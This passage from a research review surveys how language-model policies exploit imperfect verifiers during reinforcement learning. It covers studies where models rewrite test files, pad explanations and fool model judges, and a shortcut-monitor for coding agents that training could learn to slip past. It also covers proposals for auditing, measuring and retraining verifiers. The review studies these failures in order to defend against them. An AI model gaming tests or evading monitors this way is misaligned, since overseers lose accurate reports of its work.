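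Li and colleagues then compared two ways to repair a verifier that accepted both shared and scattered wrong answers. Accuracy reached 98.7% when they removed the shared wrong answer and 90.9% when they removed an equal number of scattered ones. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. Most of the 7.8-point gap also appeared without shared parameters, so only the 38-point gap is good evidence for the proposed mechanism.

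### Does this reconcile the earlier results?

The results broadly fit the explanation that a mistake spreads when it earns reward on many problems. Zhang's weak tests accepted different wrong programs on different problems, and accepted errors did not increase. Three other mistakes worked on every problem of their kind, and each spread in at least some runs: rewriting the test file on number puzzles, listing the trains on logic tasks, and writing "python" on sums.

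The formula fits the details less well. It implies that shared parameters should reduce the share of Zhang's errors, but that share stayed flat. The policy stopped producing "Let me verify" even though the verifier accepted it on every problem. Six of the eight models that could edit the puzzle's tests did not learn to do so without fine-tuning. To spread, a mistake that the verifier always accepts must still be common enough at the start and grow faster than correct answers.

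It is also hard to say when two mistakes are the same in a real language model. In the multiplication experiment, a shared error is the same string each time. The near-miss verifier accepts different numbers for different problems, but a habit of careless estimation works on every problem. Li and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and no one has measured u_eff for the language-model experiments it is meant to reconcile.

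### Exact and degraded rewards

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tracks a habit that the model had before training and that works on every problem. The study used access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block a software agent's actions. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by naming the features of the request that led to it. There were ten features and 124,416 possible requests, few enough for software to work out exactly which features mattered. The exact reward was high only if the explanation named all of those features and no others.

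They trained the model for 150 steps with this reward or a degraded version of it. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on the exact measure.

| Reward used in training | Exact score after training (one figure per run) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 0.692 |
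| Checks only that the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when the reward ignored irrelevant features. In the two runs where the reward checked only for sufficient features, the average number of features named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. With the exact reward, it fell to about four. This is direct evidence that training can amplify an existing error, since the same starting habit grew or shrank depending on the verifier.

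The results also show that the reassuring findings about random errors don't always hold. With ten features, misreading each one 15% of the time corrupts about 80% of explanations. The two policies trained this way finished below their starting score. Random errors may be easier to tolerate in a single verdict than in a reward built from many smaller verdicts.

A verifier can give badly wrong scores and still do no harm if it ranks outputs correctly. The verifier with a missing rule often scored explanations far too low, but it usually ranked the better of two explanations higher. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier ranked the worse explanation higher and multiplied this by the share of training steps in which rewards differed. The product tracked the damage well, but at the same value of this product, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage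 as those that underrated them.

They fitted this relationship after the first set of runs. In a second implementation, verifiers that overrated explanations again did more damage, but the amount of damage didn't replicate. Checking only for sufficient features caused a loss of 0.218 points in the first runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. Differences in the number of trained parameters and in numerical precision didn't explain the gap.

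### Habits that spread along with success

Work on how training changes a model's traits describes these results more generally. Even under the idealized filter, a phrase that doesn't increase reward can become more common because it tends to appear in successful outputs.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success. In a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer, even though the reward never depended on them directly. The equation closely matched these changes. "Add the first" probably spread so easily for the same reason, since it already tended to appear in correct solutions.

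*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This framework expresses the training pressures on a trait as measurable quantities. The two views differ about these pressures as much as about outcomes, and outcomes alone may not reveal the pressures. If a mistake's share of errors stays flat, it could mean that no pressure is acting on the mistake or that two pressures cancel.

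The forum post *Physics of RL* considers models that think about how to obtain reward. In its toy model, more varied training makes such thinking more likely to dominate, even when it starts out very rare. As in Li and colleagues' argument, a strategy that works in every environment earns reward more widely than a trick that works in only one. This remains a hypothesis about real training.

### Scale, run length and the rarity of honest success

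Model size explains little of the disagreement. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, close to the 1.7 billion of the smallest model that collapsed under the "python" verifier. Egashira and colleagues saw the same mix of delays, plateaus and collapse in a 32-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 did use far fewer shortcuts than the smaller GPT-5 nano, but the two may differ in more than size.

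The number of training steps doesn't explain it either. Shortcuts appeared within about 100 steps in the number puzzles and 250 in the train tasks, while Zhang found no growth after 400 or 800. The number of chances each mistake had to earn reward may explain it better. In Zhang's shorter runs, an error that passes on only one problem had at most about 26 chances. Egashira and colleagues' main runs each produced 128,000 answers, and a trigger that passes on every problem could earn reward in any of them.

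The effects of run length and of the number of problems that share a mistake are therefore hard to separate in the existing experiments. Errors specific to one problem might also grow if a policy were trained on that problem thousands of times.

Rare mistakes have far more chances to appear in commercial training than in small experiments. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes large runs that use more than 10,000 processors for weeks, with about a million training environments. Training for one recent model, Beam, included more than 100 million attempts. A loophole that a model finds once in a million attempts would turn up about 100 times in a run of that size. The chance of it appearing would be roughly 12% in 128,000 attempts and less than 1% in one of Zhang's shorter runs. Finding only inherited errors in small experiments is therefore weak evidence that large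 runs will produce only inherited errors.

A shortage of correct answers also contributes. When few outputs pass, an accepted error stands out more from its group, and the threshold u_eff > V is easier to cross. More than 90% of the shortcuts in the train tasks occurred in the harder half. But the policies that collapsed under the "python" verifier began with about one correct answer in five, and clean training took them to 86% or more, so a policy can collapse without a shortage of correct answers. A shortage also doesn't always make accepted errors grow. They did not grow in Zhang's runs, even though some problems had almost no correct programs among those that passed.

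Of these explanations, the number of problems that share a mistake fits the most results, and the number of attempts fits almost as many. For a developer, a rare loophole that works on every problem is a greater concern than a common error confined to one problem, especially in a long training run.

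## How can developers tell that a verifier is missing the mistakes that remain?

A training run leaves a full record of the policy's outputs, their rewards and the updates that followed. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method can guarantee finding errors that the verifier accepted from this record alone, because an accepted error earns the same reward as a correct output.

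### Identical rewards, different accuracy

Suppose the task is to write a program that rounds prices to whole numbers, and none of the test prices ends in .5. Some of the policy's programs round 2.5 up to 3. Others use Python's built-in rule, which rounds a half to the nearest even number and gives 2. Both kinds pass the tests. The table shows one way training could go.

| | Start | Middle | End |
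|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that round halves up | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Programs that round halves to even | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| Programs that fail the tests | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Pass rate | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy if halves must round up | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy if halves must round to even | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| Accuracy if either rule is acceptable | 80% | 90% | 95% |

Training makes the policy much worse if the customer wants halves rounded up, and much better if the customer wants them rounded to the nearest even number. The outputs, rewards and updates are the same in both cases because no test depends on how halves are rounded.

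Moya and colleagues prove that, when a fixed verifier accepts every correct output, the record has the same probability distribution whether or not some accepted outputs are wrong. An alarm based only on the record therefore goes off equally often in both cases. They also prove that even if developers know that accepted errors exist, they can't be sure which accepted outputs are wrong. For any method of identifying the errors and any accepted output, some standard of correctness fits all the rewards but makes the method wrong about that output at least half the time.

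The last result is that no adjustment to training that uses only the record is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct outputs rarer. In the rounding example, suppressing one kind of program helps one customer and harms the other. The result also applies to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which limits how much the share of accepted errors can change but not whether it rises or falls.

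The proof compares two training runs that start from the same model and make the same random choices, but have different standards of correctness. The policy writes the same first output in both, so the verifier gives it the same reward and the update is the same. The next output is then the same, and so is every later one. Developers therefore can't tell which standard applies by training longer or keeping more detailed logs.

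These are limits on what developers can guarantee without knowing more about the task. Someone who knows that halves must round up can read the logged programs and immediately find the faulty ones, and stronger tests would find them too. Both methods use information about correctness that the verifier lacks.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues propose supplementing the verifier with audits, each of which reveals whether one accepted output is correct. The pass rate is p = p_G + p_H, where p_G is the share of outputs that are accepted and correct, and p_H is the share that are accepted but wrong. Changing the policy's parameters in the direction that reduces p_H fastest can also suppress correct outputs that resemble the errors, because the same parameters produce all outputs.

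Their method removes the part of the correction that would change the pass rate. Let g be the gradient of p (the direction in which it rises fastest) and h the gradient of p_H. The method adds this term to the ordinary update:

u = −λ · h⊥, where h⊥ = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) · g

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. Since u is at right angles to g, small steps along u don't change the pass rate. Any reduction u makes in accepted errors therefore produces an equal increase in correct outputs. Accepted errors become rarer overall only if the correction reduces them faster than the verifier's reward increases them, which requires λ‖h⊥‖² > g·h.

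Developers can estimate h by auditing a random quarter of accepted outputs and counting each error they find four times. The estimate is right on average, although noisier than one from a full audit.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and a mistake in an earlier pair, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects.

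| | Accepted | Correct | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | none |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | none |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted output | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of accepted outputs | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

The audits helped, but removing the part along g had little effect on the final result. The simpler correction reached 98.4% accuracy with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of the audits. The main advantage of the full method was that accuracy rose faster. After five of the 20 rounds with full auditing, it reached 85.0%, compared with 65.6% for the simpler correction.

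Seventy-two audits probably had a large effect here because copying the hint works on every problem, so catching it on one discourages it on the others. Discouraging errors confined to single problems would likely take many more audits. The audit labels were also exact, and each run had only 320 outputs. In a run with 100 million attempts, half of them accepted, auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs would take 12.5 million audits.

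### How many outputs to audit

Measuring the miss rate takes fewer audits than correcting it in a large run. The measurement should use the policy's own outputs at several checkpoints, with the same verifier each time. Suppose the miss rate is 5% at the start and a developer wants to notice if it reaches 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong outputs needed at each checkpoint is

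n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.05 · 0.95 + 0.10 · 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The formula counts only wrong outputs because the miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. If 40% of the policy's outputs are wrong, the developer has to audit about 1,080 random outputs to find 430 wrong ones. At an error rate of 10%, the developer has to audit 4,300, and at 2%, about 21,500. Auditing only the accepted outputs saves little work, since the verifier accepts nearly all of a good policy's outputs. A developer who already knows the starting miss rate precisely needs only about 185 wrong outputs at the later checkpoint.

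These figures assume that the outputs are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures within groups of eight attempts at the same problem. If the wrong outputs in an audit came in groups of eight with that correlation, the developer would need 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.7 times as many wrong outputs, or about 2,000. Sampling one output per problem avoids this increase.

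An auditor's mistakes can distort the measured miss rate more than a small sample does. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 outputs and accepts all 900 correct ones and 5 of the 100 wrong ones. If the auditor catches every real mistake but also marks 1% of the correct outputs as wrong, it adds 9 apparent accepted errors to the 5 real ones. The measured miss rate is then 14/109, or about 13%, instead of 5%. Carefully rechecking the 14 outputs that the verifier accepted but the auditor marked wrong would correct this.

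If the verifier is a language model, auditing it with another language model is risky because the two may share errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports this overlap for false rejections. When one judge rejected a correct answer, most of the other judges also rejected it in 61–88% of cases, compared with 16–36% when the first judge accepted the correct answer.

Developers can use stored answers or a larger test suite as a hidden check on every output, which makes frequent measurement practical. They can also plot the hidden score next to the reward, as Zhou did to show that the judge's pass rate was inflated.

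### Separating types of mistake and problems

A verifier's overall miss rate can rise because the mix of mistakes has changed or because it misses more mistakes of one type, and these call for different responses. If misreadings, which the verifier often misses, have become a larger share of mistakes, the developer should look for a better way to catch them. If the verifier misses a larger share of calculation slips than before, the slips themselves have changed, perhaps because training has favoured the more convincing ones.

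Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% within one type takes about 430 wrong outputs of that type at each checkpoint, so only broad categories are practical. Developers can use results for individual problems to decide where audits would be most useful. In Zhang's runs with weak tests, sampling the untrained model had already shown which problems would have most of the accepted errors. Developers can audit such problems more heavily and still estimate the overall rate if they give less weight to results that were more likely to be sampled.

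### Testing the verifier before training

Developers can find many weaknesses in a verifier without training a policy. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this with fuzzing, which tests software by giving it large numbers of unusual inputs. Ray generated outputs with known faults and gave each to two versions of a verifier, one with deliberate bugs and one stricter. An output that only the buggy version accepts points to a missing check.

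The buggy mathematics checker treated the first number in the output as the answer and accepted 83% of wrong outputs. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and then tightening the numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. The buggy verifier for code accepted programs that only printed the expected text. It accepted 55% of wrong programs at first, 26% once it required the function to return the value, and none after Ray added hidden tests.

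Such weaknesses are easy to find by trial and error. Ray ran 100 searches against the buggy mathematics checker. Each search tried outputs from a fixed set, with only the reward as feedback. Ninety-four searches found an incorrect output that the checker accepted within two attempts, and all 100 did within four.

Because Ray planted the bugs, these rates don't indicate how common such bugs are in practice. In a test of existing software, the answer checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. All ten contained the right number but had no clearly marked final answer, so whether they count as errors depends on what the task requires. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test outputs, while math-verify could read 90. Another checker, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty requests to use software tools, but only because it couldn't read any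 of them.

Xin audited four answer checkers without needing a stricter version or human labels. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection must be an error. Other rewrites, such as adding 1, do change the meaning, so any acceptance is an error. Xin used 43 kinds of rewrite on 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts.

The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers they should have been able to handle. Two of them were the math-verify library with different settings, and they gave different results for half of the equivalent pairs. With the default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the library's failures, which should be simple to fix.

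Breaking the results down by the size of the reference answer exposed an error in one checker that an average would have hidden. The checker accepted 16% of off-by-one answers overall, but none when the reference answer was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more. A developer who tested it only on problems with small answers would have seen it accept no off-by-one answers.

### Why early checks go out of date

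That checker would become much less reliable if a later stage of training added problems with large answers. Changes in the policy can also change a verifier's miss rate, even when the problems stay the same.

A verifier that passes a test before training may still miss mistakes. If it accepts none of 60 wrong outputs, its true miss rate on similar outputs could still be as high as 5%. The test also provides no information about kinds of output that the tester didn't think to generate.

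Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a judge that researchers fine-tuned to reject strings known to fool it. In training, the average number of accepted errors fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs, but a new search found other strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi also note that a policy learned to exploit one of the process reward models Tiwari and colleagues tested, even though that model had resisted a direct attack using its gradients.

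A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set only roughly predicts what will happen in training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with 81% accuracy or less made a policy worse than when it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. In another, xVerify was far more accurate than math-verify on labelled answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

### Does the miss rate rise during training?

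Almost all the error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey come from fixed sets of outputs. They suspected that such tests understate how often a policy produces exploitable errors that the verifier accepts, but wrote that nobody had measured this directly in reinforcement learning. That was nearly true of the 58 studies they covered, although Egashira and colleagues had seen a miss rate reach 100% with errors they had built into the verifier themselves.

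The survey doesn't include Zhou's experiment, in which a frozen judge's miss rate rose from 65% to 89%. But Zhou trained with DPO and measured the rate only at the start and end of training.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on school arithmetic, using frozen judges that had no reference answers. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers. Wang then tracked the judge's miss rate, which is the share of the policy's wrong answers that the judge accepted, in windows of five steps. The rate rose in all 12 combinations of judge and policy, six of which appear below.

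| Judge | Policy size | Miss rate before training | Miss rate in steps 101–150 | Accuracy on new problems, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 22% | 54% | 61% → 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 27% | 89% | 33% → 21% |

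A test before training would have badly underestimated every one of these miss rates. It also would not have shown the differences between judges, since three of them started at 27–28% and ended between 76% and 89%. In general, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start accepted fewer errors by the end, but Wang's attempt to predict the outcome for new judges was inconclusive.

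One accepted answer is right until the final sum, where it adds the numbers of pictures that three people drew, 5, 8 and 28, and gets 31 instead of 41. Wang also checked 300 accepted answers that the hidden check had marked as wrong. The software had misread the answer in 17 of them, so the hidden check was mostly reliable.

Some of the rise in the miss rate may come from a changed mix of mistakes. Training made the policy's samples less random, which probably removed careless slips that the judges had caught. Wang also trained the policies with rewards for right answers. Applying the judges to the mistakes in those runs would show how much the miss rate rises when the reward doesn't come from a judge.

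Wang's result settles the survey's open question for small policies and judges without references. For judges with references, and for ordinary test suites, the rise is still a hypothesis. In Zhang's runs, accepted errors did not become a larger share of the rewarded programs, so the rise may be small for some test suites.

A stricter judge accepts fewer errors, but training against it can also make a policy withhold answers it knows. At the default threshold, the policies in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* learned 7–19 rewarded wrong answers per 100 training questions. At a much stricter threshold, they learned about one, but they also withheld answers they knew on 20–44 of every 100 new questions.

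### What studies should report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol to make such results easier to compare. Researchers would name the verifier's version and settings, and measure its accepted errors and false rejections separately on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They would report a trusted hidden score beside the training reward, and break results down by problem and category. They would also deliberately attack model-based verifiers, and test several random seeds and more than one model family.

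The last two items address gaps. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and several central results come from a single seed. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. The survey found audits of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks, but no training studies.

Measuring the miss rate only at the start and end of Wang's runs would have revealed its rise too late to act on it. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the rate had risen halfway from its starting value to 100% within about 45 steps, or roughly 2,900 outputs. Developers who want to stop a run in time should start measuring within the first few dozen steps.

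## Must the verifier be retrained as the policy improves?

When developers find that a verifier's miss rate is rising, they have to decide whether to update the verifier. They can refresh it from time to time, using the policy's recent outputs to retrain, extend or replace it. They can also co-train it, which means updating it during the same run as the policy, sometimes at every step.

Both methods supply examples of mistakes that were too rare to find before training. If training has raised a mistake's frequency from one output in 100,000 to 30% of outputs, about 30 of 100 newly labelled outputs would contain it. That is a reason to update the verifier, but a better fixed verifier might work just as well, and few studies have compared the two using the same amount of compute.

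### From human labels to automatic ones

The practice began with human feedback. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons as the policy changed and used them to update the reward model. Bai and colleagues did the same for a language-model assistant in 2022. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied training without these updates in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As a policy trains against a fixed reward model, its true quality first rises along with the reward, then falls while the reward keeps rising, a pattern called over-optimisation.

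Later work mostly replaced the human labels with automatic ones, which made frequent updates practical. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A process reward model scored each action to provide the reward. With a reward model trained on 10,000 games, the policy's success rate peaked at 82% after about 400 steps and then fell to 70%, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect the problem by training several reward models on different parts of the data, but their scores all rose too.

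Choudhury's remedy was to retrain the reward model in rounds. In each round, the policy played 10,000 new games. The target score for an action was the average result of the games in which the policy took that action in the same situation. If six of eight such games ended in success, for example, the target was about 0.75. The reward model learned these targets, and the policy then trained against it with a penalty for drifting from the previous round's policy. Success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9% after the first round, 85.8% after the second and 88.1% after the third.

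Fresh labels may not explain all of this gain, because each round also gave the policy more training. Another reason to retrain this reward model, unrelated to accepted errors, is that its scores estimate how often the current policy will succeed after an action, so the right score changes as the policy improves. Picking up the mug deserves a low score if the policy can't find the microwave. This reason doesn't apply to most verifiers, because a correct proof or program stays correct no matter which policy wrote it.

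### Updating a process reward model at every step

A process reward model normally needs labels for individual steps, which are expensive. According to Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, estimating step labels from further attempts takes about ten times as many samples as generating whole solutions. Their method, PRIME, needs only a right-or-wrong label for each whole solution. It defines the score of a solution y as

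r(y) = β log(π_v(y) / π₀(y))

where π_v is a language model that serves as the reward model and π₀ is the starting model. Apart from a constant, this is the earlier formula for the best policy, solved for the reward. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the score is a sum of token scores:

r(y) = Σ β log(π_v(token) / π₀(token))

A token's score is positive when the reward model gives it a higher probability, based on the text before it, than the starting model does. Training raises the total score of solutions labelled right and lowers that of solutions labelled wrong, which determines the token scores without labels for individual tokens.

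In each PRIME training step, the policy writes several solutions per problem, and an answer checker or test suite labels them. A filter drops some problems based on how often the policy solved them. The remaining labels update the reward model, and the policy trains on the checker's reward combined with the token scores. Compared with training on the checker's reward alone, PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient and ended 6.9% better on difficult mathematics problems.

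Cui and colleagues also compared reward models they updated during training with ones they left unchanged, and concluded that updating was essential to the method's success. But the checker that supplied the labels was fixed. If it accepts a wrong solution, the update trains the reward model to score that solution as correct. The comparison therefore supports updating a learned reward model that works alongside a checker, but doesn't show that the checker needed updating.

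### Training a policy and a verifier together

*RL Tango* (2025) describes a verifier that judges each step of a solution in words and then gives an overall verdict. In a solution with K steps, the policy gets 1/K for each step the verifier judges correct and loses 1/K for each other step. The policy also gets a reward from an answer checker. The verifier gets its own reward when its overall verdict agrees with the checker. After 40 warm-up steps for the verifier, training alternates three policy steps with one verifier step.

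After 200 policy steps, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer checker alone. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and the gains on them were from four problems solved to six and from three to six.

The runs didn't use equal compute. Training the policy for 200 steps also required about 107 verifier steps, including the warm-up, and a written verdict on every solution. *RL Tango* also reports that the policy needed only 60 steps to match 200 steps of ordinary GRPO. Adding the verifier's 20 updates and 40 warm-up steps brings the total to about 120, so the method still looks more efficient, but by much less than when only policy steps are counted.

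The main experiment had no frozen verifier for comparison, but a smaller one did. In it, 1.5-billion-parameter models had to join the last letters of a list of words. When the verifier stayed frozen, the policy made no progress for 20 steps and finished below a policy trained without any verifier. But this verifier's step verdicts were inaccurate from the beginning, so the result shows that a bad verifier can be worse than none. It doesn't show whether a good verifier becomes outdated as the policy improves.

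The updated verifier also had little influence late in training. With GRPO, the weight on its step verdicts decayed from 10% to 0.1%, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking, so by the end nearly all of the policy's reward came from the fixed answer checker.

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to write programs and to compare them in pairs. Test suites determine which programs are correct, and the model earns one reward for writing a correct program and another for scoring the programs in a pair correctly. The comparisons don't affect the reward for writing. They are meant to help the model choose among several of its own programs after training.

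This study had the fairest budget comparison of the co-training experiments. Ordinary training used eight attempts per problem to write programs, while the combined method used four to write programs and four to compare them. The model trained with the combined method still solved 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points more problems on three programming benchmarks, without any selection among programs.

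Singh and colleagues also tested whether the verifier needs to train on recent outputs. In one version, the model learned to compare programs it had just written, and in the other, it learned to compare programs the starting model had written before training. Using recent programs gave better results on all three benchmarks. This is good evidence that a verifier learns more from the current policy's outputs than from old ones. It doesn't show how a frozen verifier fails as a source of reward, because the policy's reward came from tests in both versions.

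### A frozen reward model, an updated one and a fixed checker

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It built a reward model that estimates whether a solution is correct, given the problem and a reference answer. It then trained two small policies with each of three verifiers: a frozen copy of this reward model, a copy updated during the run, and the rule-based checker Math-Verify.

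| Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Fixed rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to nearly 1.0 after about 120 steps, and its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

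Each update used a pair of solutions to the same problem. The current policy wrote the first, and the rule-based checker accepted it. A language model then rewrote that solution to end in a wrong answer, and the checker rejected the rewritten version. The update increased the difference between the two solutions' scores.

The wrong solutions in these pairs were therefore not the ones that had fooled the reward model. Updating may have worked because the reward model kept changing, so no single trick worked for long. Or the reward model may have benefited from learning how the current policy writes correct solutions. Training the reward model on the same number of additional pairs before the run, then freezing it, would help separate these explanations. It would also make the comparison fairer, since only the updated model received extra training.

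The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed close to 89.7% throughout the run with updates. The test set lacked the outputs that a policy finds during training, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed what updating achieved.

The table also contains the best argument against updating the verifier. The fixed checker came within about half a point of the updated reward model for both policies and didn't require training an extra model. In a test on 1,098 solutions, it rejected 204 of 549 correct ones (37%) but accepted only 15 of 549 wrong ones (2.7%). Rejecting many correct solutions slowed the policy's learning less than one might expect, whereas the policy could exploit the more flexible reward model.

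Updating the reward model also depended on the checker, which identified the correct example in every pair. The updates in PRIME, *RL Tango* and *V1* depend on a checker too. Researchers have mostly tested co-training on tasks where a checker or test suite can label every output and could therefore serve as the whole reward. The case for updating is strongest on tasks without such a checker, where the labels have to come from another source.

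### Extending a proof verifier with new labels

Written mathematical proofs are one such task. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. Mathematicians graded the first set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its grade came to theirs.

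A verifier trained this way can earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right grade, even if it invents the flaw it reports. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the problems that the verifier reports are real and justify its grade. When they included the meta-verifier's score in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same.

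The verifier's grades then served as reward for a policy that writes proofs. As the policy improved, it wrote flawed proofs that the verifier often missed on a single reading. Shao and colleagues labelled such proofs, retrained the verifier on them and repeated the cycle. At first, mathematicians did the labelling with the help of several verifier reports per proof. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them:

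1. The verifier writes n independent reports on a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each report of a problem m times, and a majority vote decides whether the report is valid.
3. If at least k of the reports with the lowest grade are valid, the proof receives that grade.
4. If no report contains a valid problem, the proof receives a 1. Any other proof goes to a mathematician or is left out.

The procedure works because the verifier catches more flawed proofs when it reads each one many times than when it reads each one once. Suppose that, in a set of 100 flawed proofs, the verifier has a one-in-five chance of noticing the flaw in 80 of them each time it reads them, and never notices the flaws in the other 20. After a single reading of each proof, it misses 84 of the 100 on average. After 16 readings, it misses each of the first 80 with probability 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, so it misses about 22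 proofs. Retraining on the labels from these repeated readings could teach the verifier to catch in one reading the flaws that used to take 16.

But the 20 proofs with unnoticed flaws all receive a grade of 1, so retraining teaches the verifier that they are correct, and more readings can't fix this. A policy that shifts towards such flaws would gain reward in every later round, and only a check independent of the automatic labels, such as grading by mathematicians, could reveal it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, which suggests that such flaws were uncommon in the proofs they checked.

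The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians also graded its best proofs, so the verifier's blind spots can't have inflated these results. To do this well, the model wrote and refined many proofs for each problem, and each proof was read up to 64 times.

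The results show that a policy can become very strong while its verifier is repeatedly retrained. Shao and colleagues don't report a run in which the first verifier stayed frozen while the policy received the same amount of training, so it is unknown how much the retraining contributed.

### A monitor that grew during training

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) makes the strongest claim for constantly updating the verifier, concluding that no fixed reward function can remain effective as a policy becomes more capable. Part of the evidence comes from training a model to fix issues in real software projects, with tests as the reward.

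Tests check only the finished code, so passing them doesn't show whether the model worked out a fix or found a shortcut. The team had already closed some shortcuts by removing information from the training environments. In a review of the model's attempts, five kinds of suspicious behaviour involving the environment had pass rates below the 60% average. But the model used one method of looking for existing solutions in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed. Training would tend to make this behaviour more common because it was associated with success.

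The team therefore added a monitor that checks the record of each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns. A match reduces the reward. After each training interval, a language-model agent reviews a sample of recent attempts, focusing on those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. Any new shortcut that keeps recurring goes on the list for the next interval.

The table gives averages over three benchmarks of software issues. A "hacked" success passes the tests but triggers the monitor, and a "clean" one passes without triggering it.

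| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked successes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Clean successes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All successes (sum of the two) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored policy passed the tests less often overall, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the wrong policy. Late in training, the unmonitored run's clean successes dropped sharply although its pass rate could remain high, so the tests alone were no longer a useful guide.

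This is good evidence that monitoring helped, but it doesn't show that the monitor had to change, because the team only compared an updated monitor with no monitor. A list of patterns written before training and never updated might have produced most of the improvement, especially if the shortcuts that gained the most reward were known from the start. Testing this would take a third run that keeps the first version of the list.

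The monitor also defined the outcome, since an attempt counted as clean if it matched nothing on the list. A shortcut that the reviewers never noticed would therefore count as a clean success. Training with a penalty could favour such shortcuts, because they earn the reward and avoid the penalty. They are unlikely to account for the whole rise of 20 points, but an independent review of the clean successes would show how much of it was real.

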